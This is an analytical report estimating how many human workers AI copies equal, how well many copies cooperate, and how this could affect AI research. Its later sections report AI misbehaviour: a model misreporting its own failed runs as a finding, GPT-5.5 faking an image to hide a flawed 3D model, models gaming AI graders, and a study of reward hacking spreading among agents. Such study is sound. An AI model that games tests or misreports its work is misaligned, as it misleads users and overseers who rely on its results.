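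Counting words also leaves out failed attempts. METR, a research group that tests how well AI agents work on their own, estimates how long a human expert would take to do each of its test tasks. It then fits a curve relating this time to a model's chance of success, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For tasks of that length, the model needs two attempts on average, and twice the tokens, even if an automatic test catches every failure. Without such a test, someone has to check the work.

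Running time is a poor measure of finished work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

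### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

One way to account for both speed and hours is to divide all the tokens a company's models produce in a day by the number needed to replace one person's working day. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did this for GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* and estimated about 7 million workers. They counted only tasks the AI could already do.

They estimated the daily tokens in two ways. For the first, they inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in the autumn of 2025 and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At the low utilization they assumed, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so this comes to roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

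The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day, up from 2.6 billion in June. Denain and colleagues assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for developers who use the model through their own software:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI thought this was roughly right because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day. But Epoch AI later noted that Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, which weakens the comparison.

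The harder question is how many tokens equal a person's working day. At 380 words a minute, someone who thinks for eight hours gets through:

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But Epoch AI also looked at METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would need 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

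The same conversions show what one copy is worth. At 50 tokens a second, a copy that never stops writes 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours:

| Basis | Tokens per human workday | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day | Workers replaced by one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 18 |
| METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million | 5.4 |
| METR's tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million | 0.5 |

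A copy could replace 18 people or half a person, depending on the conversion. METR's tasks are the better guide to software work because they measure what a model used to finish them. They may be misleading for other work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Tokens per workday contribute most to this 750-fold range, since they vary 33-fold between the first and last rows of the table. GPT-5's size and chip utilization are each uncertain by a factor of six. The size of OpenAI's fleet contributes much less, ranging only from 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e. These ranges don't fully explain the lower limit. At 19 trillion tokens a day, 400,000 workers would mean 48 million tokens each,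 so the simulation must have included some very inefficient work or a much lower daily total.

Later evidence hasn't narrowed the range much. In *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee cites research in which the number of tokens varied 30-fold when the same model worked on the same problem. Energy use also depends on how an agent works. In one Korean experiment, an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Trying several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%.

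Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's employees averaged around 1 million output tokens a day, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. Both numbers are within METR's range, but they only measure usage, and nobody knows how many hours of human work those tokens replaced.

For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover how much of the economy's work the 7 million could do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats that separately. In it, better hardware increases the number of digital workers, and better AI models increase the share of tasks they can do.

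### Dividing by the brain

An older method skips tokens and divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. With the common estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, OpenAI's inference chips equal:

10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 60 times as large as 116,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 58 million. Epoch AI also refers to "tens of millions" of workers in the article's subtitle, so the comparison is probably left over from an earlier version with a higher total.

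Correcting for hours worked narrows the gap further. The 116,000 artificial brains run day and night, while the workers in Epoch AI's estimate work eight hours a day. The brains therefore equal about 350,000 such workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

The remaining difference comes from how little computation GPT-5 needs to write at the speed of human thought. That speed is about 8.4 tokens a second:

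8.4 × (1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP) ≈ 0.8 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is at least 200 times less than the estimate for the brain. For tasks that current models can do, the number of tokens they use is better evidence than the brain's computing power, which is very hard to estimate. The brain may be a better guide to a future model that can do everything a person can.

### Why other estimates differ

Two other calculations give totals close to 7 million, but for all the AI chips in the world instead of one company's.

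*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, starts from METR's finding that agents often do a task for less than a tenth of what a software engineer would cost. The post estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. At that rate, Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100e, could do 8 million hours of work every hour. The world has roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, so the post concludes that AI could add about 1% to their number, even if it could do all their tasks.

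The comparison leaves out the difference in hours. Chips that do 8 million hours of work every hour, day and night, do as much work in a week as 34 million people who each work 40 hours.

The half-hour estimate is also uncertain. The post estimates that an hour of expert work costs $6 at the prices AI companies charge, then divides by Amazon's rental price of about $12 an hour for an H100. Anthropic paid only about $1.95 an hour in 2024, so $6 would have bought it about three hours. But AI companies charge much more than their chips cost. In early 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, $6 of revenue requires about 88 cents' worth of chip time, or 27 minutes at the price Anthropic paid. The two corrections roughly cancel out, though the figures come from different years.

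In March 2026 Bojie Li estimated that the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes 6 million H200s or their equivalent, with 60% of them running models. A server with eight chips averages 1,500 tokens a second, and each digital employee needs 100:

3.6 million ÷ 8 × (1,500 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.8 million

These employees are supposed to work 40 hours a week, but the calculation reserves server capacity for each of them for all 168 hours. If they used that capacity in shifts, the same chips could support about 28 million of them.

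After these corrections, the three estimates are much closer than their different starting points would suggest:

| Estimate | Chips running models (H100e) | Workers as published | Workers after correcting hours | Workers per 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | 0.48 million | 7 million | 7 million | 15 |
| caseymilkweed | 4 million | 8 million | 34 million | 8 |
| 01.me | 3.6 million | 6.8 million | 28 million | 8 |

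The estimates agree partly by luck, because each depends on inputs that could be several times too high or too low. Even so, around ten workers per 1,000 H100e seems a reasonable guess for the models and software tasks of 2025.

The number could be very different for other kinds of work. 01.me estimates that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person when writing code or documents, but no more than a person when clicking through ordinary desktop software. The post cites research in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same computer task. The range of 10 to 100 is the author's own judgement, but few people would dispute that agents are relatively slow at using desktop software.

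The two blog posts differ most on growth. 01.me forecasts 12.5 million digital employees in 2027, less than twice as many as in 2026, because companies will use every gain in efficiency to make their models more capable. caseymilkweed forecasts that the cost of inference will fall at least tenfold a year. If all of the savings went toward running more digital workers, the world's chips could do the work of 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027.

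The cost of a fixed level of performance has indeed fallen that fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a drop of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. But that is the drop in the cost of matching last year's best models, and a company that always runs its newest model saves much less. By 2027 there may well be enough chips to run a billion workers at the level of a 2025 model, though only for the fairly narrow range of tasks such a model can do.

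### Pitfalls of counting tokens in 2026

Updating the estimate for OpenAI with the latest token counts would be a mistake. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) reports that OpenAI now processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute for developers alone. That is about 22 trillion a day, which would equal 90 million workers at 240,000 tokens per person.

Most of those tokens probably represent no new work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens are text the agent has already read and the system has stored. If OpenAI's share is similar, only about 3 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens are new. At the 2.7 million tokens per workday that Epoch AI's median implies, those 3 trillion would equal little more than a million workers. Some of them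 are also input, which would lower the number of workers further.

Spending is a similarly poor guide to how many workers the copies equal. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. The average price of AI tokens was 99 cents per million in early September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At that price, $600 buys about 600 million tokens, or 2,500 times as many as Epoch AI estimates a person gets through in a day. OpenAI's best models cost more than average, so the true multiple is probably lower, but even 2,500 times as many tokens would not mean that each researcher has the equivalent of 2,500 assistants.

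Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agents' coding tasks took 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and questions about code. Denain and colleagues based their estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day largely on chats, which are short. The same chips would generate fewer tokens for agents working with long texts, so the estimate was probably somewhat high even for 2025.

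It is less clear whether the cost of replacing an hour of human work is rising. Ord used METR's chart of performance against cost and found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is growing exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that his method greatly overestimates these costs. In its own analysis, the length of tasks AI could do still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost.

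Redwood's result makes a steep rise in cost less likely for tasks like METR's, which suit agents well, but it may not apply to harder research. METR has also tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% from people. The models made only small contributions, so using more tokens can't yet replace a human worker in this kind of research.

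### An estimate for the end of 2027

Epoch AI published a more recent count in October 2026, based on the supply of fast memory. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes the method, which converts the memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300 chips and then into a number of agents. The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone some of these agents.

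If each copy does an hour of human work per hour and never stops, the copies would equal the output of 140 to 720 million full-time workers. Li and Bye say only that the agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined.

The claim about a country of geniuses concerns a single company, so it is useful to project the estimate for OpenAI forward as well. The calculation below starts from the 7 million workers of autumn 2025 and assumes that OpenAI still uses 44% of its chips to run models. It is an illustration with rough inputs and not a published forecast:

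| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in autumn 2025 | 7 million | 7 million | 7 million |
| Larger fleet | × 9 | × 14 | × 18 |
| Chips better suited to inference | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Change in model efficiency | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 3 |
| More tokens per workday | ÷ 20 | ÷ 7 | ÷ 2 |
| **Workers at the end of 2027** | **1.6 million** | **21 million** | **380 million** |

The fleet grows from 1.1 million H100e to 10, 15 or 20 million. OpenAI's plans and known building sites support this range. In the middle case, the fleet must grow about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports similar growth in OpenAI's compute spending, which rises threefold a year.

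The allowance for better chips is based on Li's finding that the number of agents per unit of computing power rose 1.8-fold in one year. Part of that gain may disappear with Vera Rubin.

OpenAI's best model could cost more or less per token than GPT-5 did. If the cost of a given performance kept falling 13-fold a year for all 27 months, the work GPT-5 could do in 2025 would become about 320 times cheaper. The middle case assumes that OpenAI uses this entire gain to make its models more capable, so the cost per token stays the same. In the high case the best model costs a third as much per token as GPT-5 did, and in the low case twice as much.

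The number of tokens per workday is the biggest guess, but OpenAI's figures for its own researchers give some idea of it. If the typical researcher ran 3.1 agent-workdays for $600, each agent-workday cost about $190. With GPT-5, 2.7 million tokens cost $27, so the cost of a day's work has risen about sevenfold. The comparison is crude, because the $600 is a median and the 3.1 comes from totals for the whole research organization. One researcher in ten spends more than $7,000 a day, so the average cost must be well above $190. But an agent may get more done in eight hours than a person does, which would lower the cost of a human workday.

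In the low case, OpenAI has fewer digital workers than in 2025, even with nine times as many chips. Each would do harder work, using a larger model and 20 times as many tokens.

The middle case of 21 million workers falls within the range implied by Epoch AI's newer count. A fleet of 15 million H100e would be about 14% of the world's running total if production keeps growing at its recent rate. With 44% of that fleet running models, OpenAI would have 2 to 11 million of the world's agents, equal to 9 to 45 million workers if the agents work at a person's pace around the clock. If each agent did only half a person's daily work, as on METR's most expensive tasks, the range would fall to about 1 to 6 million workers, closer to the low case.

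All three cases start from 7 million, which is a very uncertain estimate. Using the low or high end of Epoch AI's 90% interval instead would put the middle case at 1.2 million or 900 million workers.

The check supports Amodei's "millions" as a count of copies, even for the chips that OpenAI would use to serve customers. The labour he had in mind is harder to reach. A million copies that each work 10 times as fast as a person, the bottom of his range, would equal:

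1 million × 10 × 4.2 = 42 million workers

That is twice the middle case. His wording implies several million copies and speeds of up to 100 times a human's. The high case would be enough to run 9 million copies at the lowest speed.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is even more ambitious, with a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as people on only 6% of one company's compute. Adjusted for speed and working hours, they would equal 210 million workers. At about 670 tokens a second each, they would write 58 trillion tokens a day. That would equal only 21 million workers if they, like GPT-5, needed 2.7 million tokens to do one workday's work. Dean's copies are superintelligent, so they might need far fewer tokens for the same work, but existing models can't be used to test this.

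About 3.6 billion people worldwide have jobs. The low case would add 0.04% to that workforce, the middle case 0.6% and the high case about 10%, but only for tasks the AI can do. The middle case equals about 2% of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers, whose jobs are closer to what the models do, and the high case equals 38%.

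## Do many copies get as much done as many people?

Estimates of human-equivalent workers count only the tasks AI can do, and they add up the work of separate copies as if each worked alone. How much a million copies would get done depends on how often one copy's work is good enough to use and how well the copies work with each other and with the people in charge of them.

### The quality of one copy's work

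*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets a brief and the necessary files. Human evaluators pass its work if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it.

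When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous version scored 17.9%, according to 凤凰网科技.

A pass rate of 41% saves less than 41% of the human work, because someone has to find out which projects the agent got right. Suppose that checking takes an hour and that a person redoes every failed project from scratch. If the agent fails equally often on long and short projects, the median one then takes an average of:

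1 hour + 0.587 × 11.5 hours ≈ 7.8 hours

People spend 7.8 hours on each project, about a third less than 11.5 hours. At a pass rate of 2.5%, checking the agent's work would have taken more time than the agent saved. Running more copies finishes the first attempts sooner, but people still spend 7.8 hours on each project. They would save more time if they could repair the failed attempts instead of starting again.

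The index excludes projects that require talking to people, which are probably harder for agents, and back-end programming, which is probably easier for them. So it could overstate or understate how well agents do remote work as a whole.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

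Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results if an employee had submitted them. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

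Some of the mistakes would mislead anyone who relied on the results. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and still none met the standard for an employee. This is compatible with a 41% pass rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, because the index counts every project that turns out well, while Epoch asks whether it could hand over a task permanently. So far Epoch has dropped one task from the test because it could hand that task over. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

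### Work that copies can't divide

Even copies that did perfect work couldn't finish a large job as fast as their numbers suggest. Some steps have to wait for others, since nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes the resulting limit. If a share *s* of the job consists of steps that must follow one another, *n* workers can speed it up by a factor of:

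1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Take a job that needs 100 hours of work, 10 of them in sequence:

| Copies | Hours to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The first ten copies save 81 hours, and the next 999,990 save only 9 more.

Amdahl's law limits people too, so it isn't a reason to think that a million copies would do less than a million people. It also applies only when the copies share a job, so a million copies that each read a different contract don't have to wait for one another. The limit matters most for large joint projects, such as developing a drug or the next AI model.

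Duplicated effort may be a bigger problem for copies than for people. Suppose 100 researchers each choose one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. Some of them will choose the same one, so together they try only about 63:

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63

If the researchers are copies of a single model and all prefer the same ten ideas, together they will try at most ten. A hundred people with different training and tastes would probably try more.

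Repeated attempts by the same model have a similar weakness, because a model that lacks a skill will still lack it on the hundredth attempt. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a July 2026 test in which the systems solved an average of 2.6% of the hardest tasks. One setup used $630 worth of computing power and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time. The best models have improved since then.

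### A thousand agents on one proof

Copies can also work faster than people, which shortens even the steps that must be done in order. In the 100-hour job, 100 copies working ten times as fast as people would finish in 1.1 hours instead of 10.9. But if five of the sequential hours are spent waiting for a machine, the job still takes 5.6 hours.

Copies can also read everything the others have written, and a company can give them different roles so that they don't all pursue the same idea. Anthropic tried this on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. The agents had to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026 dozens of agents finished the first complete version. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents has since reproduced the result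 with general-purpose tools.

The Russian site iXBT describes the second run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, but didn't tell them how to organize the work. One agent led the other 999, and within ten minutes it had set up a shared database where agents could claim tasks, publish plans and record finished work, so they didn't duplicate each other's efforts.

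The leader first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After 27 minutes they had proved three. The leader then set aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time they had, and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. One agent had given the hardest statement less than a 1% chance of success. About 750 helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks for it, up to ten levels deep, and finished after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

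The September run took 11 days, so the larger team was about nine times as fast. The number of agents explains only part of this. The second team had a newer model and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary results, from the first run, and it needed only a third of the 6 billion output tokens:

6 billion tokens ÷ 264 hours ≈ 23 million tokens an hour

2 billion tokens ÷ 28.7 hours ≈ 70 million tokens an hour

If "dozens" means fewer than 100, Anthropic used at least ten times as many agents but got only three times as many tokens an hour. The average agent in the second run wrote about 19 tokens a second. Perhaps the agents spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check their work or for new tasks.

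Still, the run shows that a thousand copies can divide a very hard problem among themselves with almost no human help. But they could check their results with Lean, and most jobs have no comparable test. Once Lean accepts a proof, every other agent can build on it without reading it.

### Faults that copies share

Where no automatic test exists, a company can ask some copies to check the work of others. This helps less than it seems to if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose one copy overlooks 20 out of 100 faults. If three copies overlooked faults independently of one another, they would together miss fewer than one:

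100 × 0.2³ = 0.8

Now suppose that no copy of the model can recognize 10 of the 20 faults. Three copies reviewing the work will miss slightly more than 10, and a thousand will still miss 10. Human reviewers have blind spots too, but a company can choose people with different backgrounds. It can also use a model from another developer, which may or may not have the same weaknesses.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence that AI workers and AI reviewers share faults. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in the right order but overrated their work. According to The Decoder, it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high.

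The Center says this is because a judge has to open the files in professional software and examine them as a client would, and agents are especially bad at using such software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, although the 3D model it had made was flawed. A reviewer has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to notice this.

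An AI reviewer may also encourage the wrong kind of work. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, adding reviewers of the same kind could make the results look better without making them more useful.

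AI reviewers can be very reliable when they have a clear rule to apply. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) had an OpenAI model review code written by other copies of itself, and it approved only 1 of the 172 submissions that broke the rules. However, catching the cheating didn't stop other copies from imitating it.

### How cheating spread among 20,000 agents

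A shared record helps agents avoid duplicated work, but it also exposes them to each other's bad habits. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, but it cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

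When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read the code their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 34% of the agents who saw the cheat then cheated, although the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case.

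Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and the system didn't label any work as accepted. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

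Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

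Cheating carried over to new problems only in some cases. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show which company's models are more honest.

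These experiments probably overstate how fast cheating would spread in ordinary work, because honest code could not pass the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But they show that testing one copy alone, as the Remote Labor Index does, can be a poor guide to how a thousand copies will behave together.

### How many copies can one person direct?

If copies can't fully check one another, people have to do some of the checking. The best evidence of how this works in practice is OpenAI's report on its own research organization. In mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one copy per researcher working around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time.

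In October, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This can't continue for long, since twelve more doublings would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, though its count includes agents that other agents have started.

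AI use varies widely between people. The heaviest tenth of OpenAI's researchers use AI at least about 12 times as much as the median researcher. Fortune notes that a few users seem comfortable with many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. Many researchers may therefore be able to direct more copies than they do now, once they learn how or have better tools.

Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, has already gone much further, running 100 agents at a monthly OpenAI cost of $1.3 million, or $13,000 each. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the optimized cost at about $3,000 per agent. This shows that a developer can keep 100 agents running, but not that anyone can check their output.

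Directing agents is also a different job from doing the work. For one software project, OpenAI didn't let its engineers write any code by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure to pursue large goals, and providing these became the engineers' main job. This preparation takes time, but a company may need to do it only once for many copies.

Other parts of the work need human attention every time. OpenAI's researchers intervene in many of the longer tasks and still do most of the high-level planning, which makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, consistent with Amdahl's law.

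The law also gives a rough limit on what one person can achieve with any number of copies. Suppose someone needs 36 minutes to explain, steer and check a task that would take six hours to do by hand. Those 36 minutes are a tenth of the original work, so the copies can multiply this person's output by ten at most:

6 hours ÷ 36 minutes = 10

If the copies work at human speed, the person can keep ten of them busy. If they work ten times as fast, each finishes its task in 36 minutes, and the person can keep up with only one. On these assumptions, a million copies working at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, would need a million people directing them at any given time, day and night.

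The 36 minutes are an assumption, and the limit would be much higher for longer tasks. If the same 36 minutes were enough for a task that takes a person 60 hours, the person could get 100 times as much done as they would alone. Better models should raise the limit, because they can work longer before they need correction. Copies can also direct other copies, as in the Fermat run, where one agent managed 999 others and Lean checked their work. For most other work, a company with a million copies would have to choose between hiring many supervisors, trusting copies to supervise each other despite their shared faults, and using results that nobody has checked.

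## What would labour on this scale do to AI research and the economy?

AI companies already use their models for AI research, and that is probably the first job they would give to a few million more copies. Frontier labs employ roughly 10,000 people. In the middle projection for the end of 2027, OpenAI's models do the work of 21 million people on 44% of its chips. If OpenAI gave 6% of its chips to this research, the share Dean assumes in AI 2027, the copies would equal:

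21 million × 6 ÷ 44 ≈ 2.9 million workers

That is nearly 300 for every person at a frontier lab. People who study the question disagree widely about how much this would speed up research, but the speedup would be less than 300-fold.

### Copies that improve copies

A better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or copies that are better at research. Those copies then find the next improvement sooner. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this loop could produce extremely fast progress even without more chips. They are describing future systems that can do all of AI research, including choosing the questions.

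Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The outcome depends on a returns parameter, usually called *r*. It is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when the research effort behind them doubles once. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

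rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and θ only sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In these terms, *r* = λ ÷ (1 − φ).

Once copies do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort grows in step with *A*. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

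| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Making the algorithms 32 times as efficient takes five doublings, which would take less than a year and a half in one case and more than 15 years in another. With *r* at 2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

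Eth and Davidson think past algorithmic progress suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research that found this possible, but they call its evidence imperfect and mixed.

Eth and Davidson also point out that if every doubling needed a new 90-day training run, each would take at least three months, whatever the value of *r*. They think this limit can be avoided, because better algorithms can shorten the runs and some improvements, such as better tools for agents, need no new run.

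### Experiments need chips

The more serious objection is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had 300 times as many researchers and the same hardware, each would have a three-hundredth as much computing power for experiments, and most of the new researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Buses and drivers have an elasticity of about zero, since a second driver doesn't let a bus carry more passengers. Gas and electricity have a high elasticity for heating a house, because a household can replace one with the other.

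Suppose labour and experiments count equally at the start, and the company adds labour but no chips. Whitfill and Wu's formula then gives these increases in effective research effort:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | × 32 |
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | × 330 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, extra labour can raise research output only up to a ceiling when compute is fixed. At 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve barely more than ten times as many would, and the feedback loop dies out. In the equation, the loop can then continue only if φ, which measures how past progress affects further progress, exceeds 1. But in that case even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

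One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This implies that σ is about 2.58, which means labour and computing can easily replace each other.

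But the largest models grew at the same time. If an experiment has to be close to the size of a leading model to be informative, the price of one experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them. Under this assumption, the same data give an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then be almost useless without extra experiments.

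The data can't settle which reading is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and many of the salaries were pieced together from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful because much of the computing that OpenAI counted as training in 2024 was not used for final training runs.

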